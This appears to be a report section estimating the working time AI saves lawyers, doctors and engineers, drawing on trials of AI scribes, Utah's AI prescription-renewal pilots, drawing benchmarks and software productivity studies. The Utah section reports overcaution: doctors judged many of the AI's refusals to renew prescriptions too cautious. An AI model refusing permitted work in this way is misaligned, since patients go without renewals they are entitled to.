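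As with the 2025 totals, growing demand may be hiding time saved, and lawyers may have spent the saved time on more thorough work. Thomson Reuters' *AI makes lawyers work more, not less* cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, to warn that expected efficiency gains may not appear. But the figures rule out a large fall in total hours by mid-2026.

### Who gains from a saved hour

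As with engineering contracts, who gains depends on how the work is billed. If AI cuts a ten-hour job at $400 an hour to six hours, a firm that bills by the hour loses $1,600 in revenue unless it bills the other four hours to other work, while a firm that charges a fixed fee loses none. A firm that bills by the hour and has few new clients has little reason to use AI fully.

Rising rates have eased this problem. A 7 percent rise makes up for losing about 6.5 percent of hours (1.07 × 0.935 = 1.00). Average profits at large and midsize firms grew by 13 percent in 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Firms Heading For a Downturn?*, so most partners have felt little pressure to change how they charge.

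Clients have long pushed for alternatives to hourly billing, usually without much success. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expects clients and firms to swap positions (Fortune, 2025). Once clients realise that AI can do in minutes what took hours, they may ask to pay by the hour, while firms offer flat fees. One Ashurst executive expected AI to affect fees directly two to five years after the firm's 2024 report (Gottlieb, *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says*).

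Professional rules limit how much of the gain from faster work a law firm can keep. Under the American Bar Association's rules, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time actually spent, including time spent instructing AI and checking its output. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. In practice, competition may matter more than these rules, because clients rarely know how long a job took.

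### Rules that keep lawyers involved

In the United States, with limited exceptions, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice or represent someone else in court. A company can sell software to lawyers or blank forms to the public, but it risks breaking the ban on unauthorised practice if its AI advises a client directly. The share of professionals who see unauthorised practice of law as a major threat from AI rose from 36 to 50 percent in a year, according to Bad Faith.

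Lawyers also have to check AI output. Guidance from the State Bar of California, which Choi and colleagues quote, requires a lawyer to "critically review, validate, and correct" it. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write without AI and cites 20 cases. Checking each case for five minutes would take 100 minutes, a sixth of those ten hours, although a careful lawyer would have done some of this checking anyway.

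Lawyers who don't check AI output can be penalized. Midwest Frontier AI lists fines in New York and Iowa and a temporary suspension in Colorado. It also mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented about 1,400 cases worldwide in which AI errors reached a court filing, more than 955 of them in the United States, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. There have been roughly 40 million US cases since the start of 2023, so about one in 41,000 had a documented error. LexBlog warns that the count includes only errors that somebody caught, and that most of the 40 million cases may not have involved AI. If lawyers used AI in 5 percent of them, the rate would be about one in 2,100. Lawyers had a duty to check these filings, so even this low rate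 doesn't show how often unchecked AI output would be wrong.

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts, in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). In June 2026, Garfield won a trial against a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026), which adds that Australia has licensed no equivalent firm. Robbie's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial and that the client paid less than $1,000.

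In that case, AI did a lawyer's preparatory work without a lawyer checking it, a situation the student trials did not test. But it may not have replaced many billable hours, because without AI a creditor with a small claim might have written off the debt or gone to court alone. The other side still paid for two lawyers.

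## Time saved in medical practice

Researchers measure how doctors spend their time by following them with a stopwatch or by reading the logs of the software that holds patients' records. These studies suggest that American doctors spend about half the working day on records and other desk work. AI tools that draft visit notes have so far cut that time by a few minutes to about 20 minutes a day.

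### How doctors spend the day

In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues had observers follow 57 American doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the day face to face with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. Those who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of work each night. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives a similar ratio of two hours of paperwork for every hour of patient care.

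A newer study, *Road to Better Work-Life Balance?*, analysed software logs for 317 primary care doctors. They worked just over 9 hours a day on average, including 6 hours 48 minutes in visits and 2 hours 10 minutes at their desks. Nearly an hour and a half of their work came after the last patient had left.

The visits themselves include a lot of typing. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, observers watched 211 visits at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former US soldiers. Clinicians spent 35 percent of the average in-person visit on the record. Applying that share to the 317 doctors gives

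(6.8 × 0.35) + 2.2 = 4.6 hours

or about half of a 9-hour day. This combines two different groups of doctors, so it is approximate, but it agrees with the 2016 figure.

*National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports a higher figure, nearly 6 hours of active record use for every 8 hours of scheduled patient care. The 6 hours include work outside clinic hours and the 8 hours don't, so this doesn't mean that physicians spend three quarters of their working day on records.

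Hospital doctors also spend much of their time at a screen. Doctors in a large community hospital spent 3.8 hours a day on electronic health records, or 37 percent of their working time, and the share rose to 45 percent for interns (Verma, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020, *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital*). Emergency doctors spend more than a third of a shift on the computer and another one to two hours on it afterwards (*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*). Doctors in a German eye hospital spent 40 percent of their time with patients and 30 percent on documentation, and senior staff documented less than juniors (*A Time Study of Physicians' Work in a German University Eye Hospital*).

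Besides writing notes, doctors read old records, order tests and answer messages. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of AI scribe studies, reports that 12 dermatologists spent 90 minutes a day on documentation before they had AI, and that a group of 3,442 doctors spent about 5 minutes a visit on notes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day spends about 100 minutes on notes. A tool that wrote every note with no need for checking would therefore save about a fifth of an eight-hour day. To save more, AI would have to take over other desk work or part of the visit.

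### Tools that write the visit note

An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In simulated visits, scribes cut documentation from 36 to 11 percent of visit time, but the visits were not significantly shorter, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Studies with real patients have found smaller savings.

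*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at UCLA with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, one group used Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, another used a rival, Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with the third group, though the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 17 percent. DAX made no significant difference. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX.

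Low use explains much of this. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If all the saving came from those visits, Nabla cut the writing time in them by about 32 percent (9.5 ÷ 29.5). The 23 seconds also imply that a note normally took about 4 minutes, so 20 notes would fill 17 percent of an eight-hour day. The identity for hours saved then gives

0.17 × 0.295 × 0.32 = 0.016

or 1.6 percent of the day. Using Nabla in every visit would raise the saving to about 5 percent, if it helped as much in the visits where doctors chose not to use it. It probably wouldn't, since doctors presumably used it where they expected the most benefit.

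A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 66 clinicians, 48 of them doctors, who received a scribe called Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. All had agreed in advance to use it, and median use was 71 percent of notes. After the researchers removed a few extreme values, the saving was 0.34 hours per eight-hour day, or about 20 minutes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the published figure as 0.36 hours, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* rounds the saving up to 30 minutes.

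Studies of larger rollouts followed clinicians who chose whether to use a scribe, so their results are less reliable than the trials'. In one, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic institutions with about 6,800 who did not. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled care, but only 13.4 fewer minutes on the record as a whole, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

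The table converts these results to minutes a day, assuming 20 visits where a study reports seconds per note or visit.

| Study | Clinicians using a scribe | Measured saving | Minutes a day | Share of eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla | About 80 | 23 seconds a note | 8 | 1.6% |
| UCLA trial, DAX | About 80 | 5 seconds a note (not significant) | 2 | 0.3% |
| Wisconsin trial, Abridge | 66 | 0.34 hours a day | 20 | 4.3% |
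| Five academic institutions | 1,809 | 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 13 | 2.8% |
| One medical group, frequent users | 45 | 13.6 minutes a day | 14 | 2.8% |
| Large rollout | 3,442 | 12 seconds a visit more than non-users | 4 | 0.8% |

The last row shows why a comparison group matters. In that rollout, note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit for scribe users, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for doctors without a scribe.

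Most of these figures include the time doctors spend correcting the draft, because the software logs count editing as well as writing. The corrections are necessary. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded nearly 8,000 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a model may miss errors that a doctor who was in the room would notice.

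Doctors tend to report saving more time than the logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the source of the medical group's figure of 13.6 minutes a day, most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The logged saving was just over an hour in a five-day week, and that figure covers only frequent users.

### Where the saved minutes went

The saved time did not clearly shorten the working day. Afshar and Baumann found no significant reduction in work outside clinic hours once they excluded the most extreme 3 percent of values. Some of the saved time went to seeing more patients. At the five academic institutions, adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. With 40 scheduled hours a week, they would have saved about 67 minutes, and half a visit takes about 12 minutes, so less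 than a fifth of the saved time would have gone to additional visits.

Much of the rest may have gone into the visits. Wisconsin clinicians described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain, and measures of exhaustion improved in both trials. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* suggests that the minutes saved in the five-institution study are too few to explain all of the change in burnout. A doctor who no longer has to type while listening may feel better without gaining any free time.

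The clearest replacement of hours in Wisconsin was among virtual scribes, who write clinicians' notes remotely. A study that timed only doctors would have missed it. Before the rollout, 250 of the health system's clinicians used virtual scribes. By January 2026 only 35 did, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

Even Wisconsin's 4.3 percent is less than a sixth of Goldman's 28 percent for healthcare practitioners, though the two figures measure different things. If doctors spent 28 percent of their hours on tasks exposed to AI, and AI halved the time those tasks took, they would save 14 percent of their time, or 67 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is two thirds of the 100 minutes they spend on notes. Scribes alone are unlikely to save that much, so AI would also have to help with messages, chart review and orders.

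### Diagnosis on paper and in clinics

Language models have done better at diagnosis than these time savings suggest. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into exercises in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests. Their system diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors could not consult colleagues or reference works. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, so the result is better evidence about rare diseases than about routine clinic work.

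In a written case, the solver can also ask what the abdomen felt like and get an answer, while in a clinic somebody has to examine the patient first. The written record is accurate too, whereas real patients forget things and change their story.

Google tested AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat, at an academic primary care practice. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from people with urgent concerns and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, although it could not see the patients' records. A study with real patients is stronger evidence than a written test, but this one was designed to assess feasibility, and the researchers call for larger comparisons.

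Doctronic, a company whose chatbot gives medical advice, compared its AI with clinicians in urgent-care telehealth cases. The AI and the clinicians reached the same diagnosis in four out of five cases, and their treatment plans were compatible in 99 percent, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Treatment may have matched more often than diagnosis because clinicians give the same advice for many minor illnesses. The company ran the study itself, and agreement with a clinician doesn't show that either was right.

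AI can also improve medical care without saving the clinician any time. In 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, an AI system read the record during the visit and warned the clinician about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the system, 39,849 in total. Clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. However, a clinician still saw every patient and had to read the warnings as well.

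An AI model that only made good diagnoses would save doctors little time, because they rarely set aside time for diagnosis. In a routine visit, they often form a diagnosis while they listen to and examine the patient. The average visit at the Veterans Health Administration took 24 minutes, of which about 8 minutes went on the medical record. The other 16 went mostly on things a chatbot can't do or that patients may want a person to do. Surgeons would also still have to perform operations.

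AI may save doctors more time by taking patients' histories than by diagnosing them. Suppose an AI interviews each patient before the visit, which saves the doctor 6 minutes of questions but adds 2 minutes of reading. Over 20 visits, the net saving is 80 minutes, or 17 percent of an eight-hour day, far more than any scribe has saved. If the doctor asks most of the questions again, the saving disappears. AMIE's results make the saving plausible, but they concern safety, accuracy and acceptance. Only timed visits could show whether doctors more often save this time or lose it by repeating questions.

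### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

AI can entirely replace a doctor's decision only if it has permission to act without a doctor. In January 2026, Utah began testing this with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions online so that patients don't have to visit a doctor's office.

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited period if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The state calls this "regulatory mitigation". Its agreement with the company Doctronic covers AI renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The list of eligible drugs began with 192 for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according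 to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state has since removed two. The list excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly, and the company checks 10 percent of cases. The third relies on random sampling. The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the patient's information conflicts or suggests a problem with the drug. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Pharmacists can also send any AI renewal to a doctor at the company, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

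Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of those refusals and considered the rest too cautious. Overall agreement with the first reviewer was therefore

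(0.72 × 0.91) + (0.28 × 0.69) = 0.85

or 85 percent. Clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and saw only the information that the AI had gathered. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. At that stage, the office had no robust evidence that patients benefited.

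The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs, and the office must still approve the move. The change is sensible, but 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no dangerous decision among 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, by the same calculation as for GDPval's catastrophic errors.

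Early on, in an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) responded that same month, saying that the pilot already included substantive adjustments and guardrails and that the department looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. The two have since set up a joint working group.

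Another objection, quoted in Drug Topics (2026), is that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, points out that patients who skip the visit also miss a chance for preventive care, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

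In the first phase, the pilot replaces none of the doctors' decisions, because a doctor reviews every request. In the second, out of every 100 requests, a doctor would see the 28 that the AI declines and about 7 of the 72 it approves, leaving about 65 that no doctor sees. If Doctronic eliminated the overcautious refusals, that number would rise to about 73.

The effect on a working day would still be modest. If AI took over 65 percent of renewals for a hypothetical doctor who handles 15 a day at 2 minutes each, the doctor would save about 20 minutes a day, the same as with the scribe in Wisconsin. The saving is larger where the patient would otherwise have needed an appointment, since a 24-minute visit takes as long as 12 renewals.

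### Other pilots in late 2026

Doctronic's agreement ran until October 2026, and Utah law allows up to two 12-month extensions, each requiring a new decision. Utah has meanwhile approved Legion Health and August AI, which also renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which assesses patients and guides them through physical therapy exercises.

In October the state went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults with milder acne. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription, so each one takes more doctors' decisions than an ordinary appointment would. The pilot can move to weekly reviews after the fact only if the AI agrees with doctors at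 least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never misses a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

Utah officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have programmes that can relax rules for new technology, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Doctronic has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming.

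### Licences, liability and payment

Every prescription in Utah's pilots is still issued under the licence of a doctor employed by the company, who is legally the prescriber, so the pilots loosen the rules on prescribing less than headlines suggest. One doctor could in principle be responsible for thousands of AI renewals, so the hours saved depend on how many the state requires that doctor to read.

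Utah can't waive the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical software, but the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt under federal law from medical device regulation, provided the clinician can independently review the reasons for its advice. The exemption makes it easier to sell AI that keeps a doctor involved than AI that replaces one.

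Malpractice law also reduces the time AI saves. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm, mostly because few such cases have reached them. Utah leaves patients' right to sue intact and requires companies to insure themselves against AI errors. Until insurers and courts settle how much checking is enough, a doctor whose name is on the prescription has good reason to spend time checking it.

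Payment influences what happens to the minutes that remain. A practice that is paid per visit loses income when an AI renewal replaces one, unless it fills the appointment with another patient. If AI shortens the visit instead, the practice normally receives the same fee and can see more patients. This favours tools that shorten visits, such as scribes, over tools that replace them. Salaried doctors may gain little from working faster if their employer adds patients to the schedule. Utah lists payment for AI services among the policy questions it still has to examine. Low-priced subscriptions such as Nolla's avoid this question because patients pay directly.

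## Time saved in engineering practice

Engineering has less direct evidence on time saved than law or medicine. For civil, mechanical and electrical engineers, the evidence is mainly studies of how they spend their time and tests of AI on drawings and design problems. The best measurements of time and output come from software, where AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write but has had a much smaller effect on finished products.

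### How engineers spend their time

An engineer's week can include calculations, drawings and computer models, specifications, reports, meetings, site visits and reviews of colleagues' work. The mix depends on the field. Civil engineers inspect construction sites, while mechanical and electrical engineers are more likely to test prototypes or circuits.

Engineers spend much of their time dealing with other people. In *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering* (2008), engineers in their first year of work estimated that this took about 60 percent of their time, whether face to face, by telephone or through written documents. Tenopir and colleagues observed 103 engineers who designed and tested products at six firms in the United States and India, and found that they spent about a quarter of the day finding or using information. The two shares overlap, because asking a colleague a question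 counts towards both.

If AI halved the time engineers spend on everything except dealing with people, it would save

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

or 20 percent of the week. The saving could be larger, because AI can also draft e-mails and reports, or smaller, because part of the 40 percent is site and laboratory work. Goldman's 37 percent for architecture and engineering doesn't account for this split.

### Reading and redrawing plans

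GDPval's main comparison includes only five tasks per occupation, so it provides little evidence about engineers. In *CivilCADBench*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models more thoroughly on 232 pages of construction drawings for real bridges and tunnels. The models answered questions about the drawings, rebuilt printed pages as editable computer-aided design (CAD) files, and adapted existing designs to new dimensions. A program then compared their files with the designers' originals.

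The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about one sheet | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| Answering questions about a set of about 30 pages | 69.4% | 94.5% |
| Rebuilding one page (overall score out of 100) | 59.8 | 91.2 |
| Rebuilding one page with lines on the right layers (out of 100) | 40.8 | 59.9 |
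| Rebuilding a whole set (overall score out of 100) | 36.6 | 87.8 |
| Calculating the values that change in a new design | 40.3% | 47.9% |

Engineers often have only prints of an old structure that needs repair, so part of their work is redrawing those pages. AI could probably save a lot of time here, because an engineer can check most of a new drawing quickly by laying it over the old one.

The layers in a CAD file need a separate check because a print doesn't show them. Each layer is a named group of lines, such as reinforcement, dimensions or text, so an engineer can select or change all the reinforcement at once. A file with every line on the wrong layer can still print perfectly. Only 62 percent of the points that GPT-6 Astra drew in the right place were on the right layer. This weakness may not last, since GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, did better on layers, and developers can train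 models on pairs of prints and original files without labelling them.

Consistency across pages is another problem. The same beam may appear in a plan, a cross-section and a table of materials, and its length has to match in all three. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt sets of 5 to 14 pages, it reproduced 85 percent of the values that appeared on more than one page. The models took only 1.2 to 2.5 times as many steps for a whole set as for a single page, so they did much less work on each page.

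*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models had more trouble with large drawings. It asked 11 models 377 questions about 107 mechanical, architectural and transport drawings, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 53 percent. It didn't test any GPT-6 model, and progress on *CivilCADBench* suggests that the best score would be higher now.

Their analysis of the errors will probably remain relevant longer. Of the errors they classified, 47 percent came from failing to work out how parts of the drawing related to one another, and only 12 percent came from misreading a detail. In a separate test with four models, adding overlapping close-ups of each drawing raised the average score from 36 to 49 percent, so part of the problem was that the models couldn't see the drawings well enough.

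In *AECV-Bench*, Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern that models might read the text printed on a building drawing without understanding the drawing. Even GPT-6 Astra shows some sign of this. It correctly answered 96 percent of *CivilCADBench*'s questions about tables, but only 87 percent of those that required knowing what a printed count covered.

### Adapting a design

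The models did worst at design. In each of the 19 design tasks, a model received an existing page, the rest of the drawing set and some new dimensions. GPT-6 Astra removed 82 percent of the old values that needed to be removed but calculated only 48 percent of the new ones correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that returning the old page unchanged would have scored 6 points higher.

These errors spread because the values depend on one another. Take a concrete slab that becomes 25 cm wider, from 325 to 350 cm. If its reinforcing bars are 25 cm apart, with one at each edge, then

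number of bars = (width ÷ spacing) + 1

and the number rises from 14 to 15. With bars 6 metres long, the total length of steel rises from 84 to 90 metres. A model that widens the slab but forgets the extra bar also gets the steel order and the cost wrong.

In one of the real tasks, the top of a bridge support became wider and skewed, but GPT-6 Astra kept it rectangular. It got three kinds of bar right but made a fourth 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and left a fifth unchanged, so every total was wrong.

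At this level of accuracy, AI would save little time on such a job, because an engineer can't tell which half of the values is wrong without recalculating them all. The newer model also improved least on design, by 8 points compared with 31 for rebuilding a page. However, 19 tasks are too few to show how fast AI is improving at design.

Comparing a file with the designer's own doesn't check whether the structure is strong enough or complies with building codes, and a sound design can lose marks for differing from the designer's. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced EngDesign, a test that avoids the second problem by running each design through simulations and other automatic checks of its performance. The test covers nine fields, including structures, mechanical systems, robotics and analog circuits. Simulation could also reduce checking time at work, at least where engineers trust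 it to predict real performance.

### From slower to faster in software

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, though the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because AI coding tools have improved so much since.

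METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. Neither estimate clearly differs from zero.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why these figures are probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and AI may help those developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

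A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a saving of 45 percent. The pilot was small, covered only one task, and didn't measure the saving over working without AI, but it suggests that measurements of time saved can go out of date within months.

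METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that models were still improving rapidly.

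A model's time horizon does not measure how much time it saves, because models fail at half the tasks of that length and a person still has to instruct them and check every result. Models are also weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, where a computer can often check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing a bridge's route or type of foundation is probably more like designing such tests than like fixing a program.

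### More code, but fewer extra products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026.

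AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised each user's output by 46 percent. The pull requests also got larger, which is evidence against developers splitting up their work to meet the target. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

Reviewers struggled to keep up with about twice as many pull requests each. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The stable reversal rate is reassuring, but the new code could still have flaws that nobody has noticed.

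Other studies measured what happened after review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. With every generation of AI tools, developers saved 180 percent more changes to their code but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that users install. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months did not.

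*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found an even smaller effect in data from 718 companies. AI agents increased pull requests by 23 percent but did not significantly increase the number of issues (individual pieces of work) that developers finished. The data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent in finished issues. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

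If people work the same hours and produce r times as much, the time saved on each unit of output is

1 − (1 ÷ r)

The table applies this to the three studies.

| Study | Measure of output | Increase | Implied time saved per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Saved changes to code | 180% | 64% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | 46% | 32% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 30% | 23% |
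| Chen and Stratton | Pull requests | 23% | 19% |
| Chen and Stratton | Finished issues | At most 12% | At most 11% |

These conversions are rough because none of the studies recorded total hours and releases vary in size. Companies and developers also chose when to adopt AI. The pattern is still clear, and the figures for finished work are better guides to hours saved than the figures for code.

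Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If both count equally, with each measured as a multiple of its starting level, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are only for illustration. With human effort unchanged, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. To raise output further, AI would have to take over some of the reviewing and other later work too.

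The extra output did not clearly reduce the hours developers worked. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were active on about one more day a month than before. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, although their data are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8 percent in the number of engineers at firms that adopted AI agents. Their data end in March 2026, before the strongest current models were released.

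### Applying the software results to bridges and machines

The need for review probably limits the time AI can save even more in physical engineering than in software. A developer can test a program in seconds and reverse a bad change the same day, but a civil engineer may not find an error until a contractor has poured the concrete, when fixing it means demolition. Engineers therefore have reason to check a design more carefully before construction than developers check code before using it, which leaves a smaller share of the time for AI to save.

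Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates of the gains may not apply elsewhere. Developers also work almost entirely in text that a model can read and edit directly, while much of the information engineers use is in drawings, specialised files or the ground.

AI is likely to save time sooner in chip design than in ground engineering, even if it is equally well trained in both. Electrical engineers can simulate a digital circuit thoroughly before anyone makes it, and an AI can use the same simulator to correct its own mistakes. The accuracy of a foundation simulation, however, is limited by the soil samples it is based on.

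At the software company, AI raised output by 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Like old code, old bridges and factories have incomplete records and undocumented changes, so AI might save less time on repairing or extending them than on new designs. This is only an analogy, but engineering firms could test it with their own time sheets.

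### The engineer's seal

Before construction begins, a licensed professional engineer usually has to sign and seal the design of a structure that affects public safety. The seal means the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes this as direct control and personal supervision from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design doesn't meet that standard, so an engineer can't simply approve a design that an AI produced alone.

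To be in responsible charge in North Carolina, engineers must know the project's requirements and limitations, have the authority to change or reject work as it develops, keep the calculations and be able to answer questions about their decisions. The engineer bears the burden of proving responsible charge, according to an ethics presentation from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026).

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, says that engineers must be able to reproduce an AI's output without using AI. They don't have to redo every calculation, but they can't rely on an analysis they wouldn't know how to do themselves. AI can still speed up familiar work under this requirement, but it is harder for a firm to replace experienced engineers with people who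 only know how to instruct a model.

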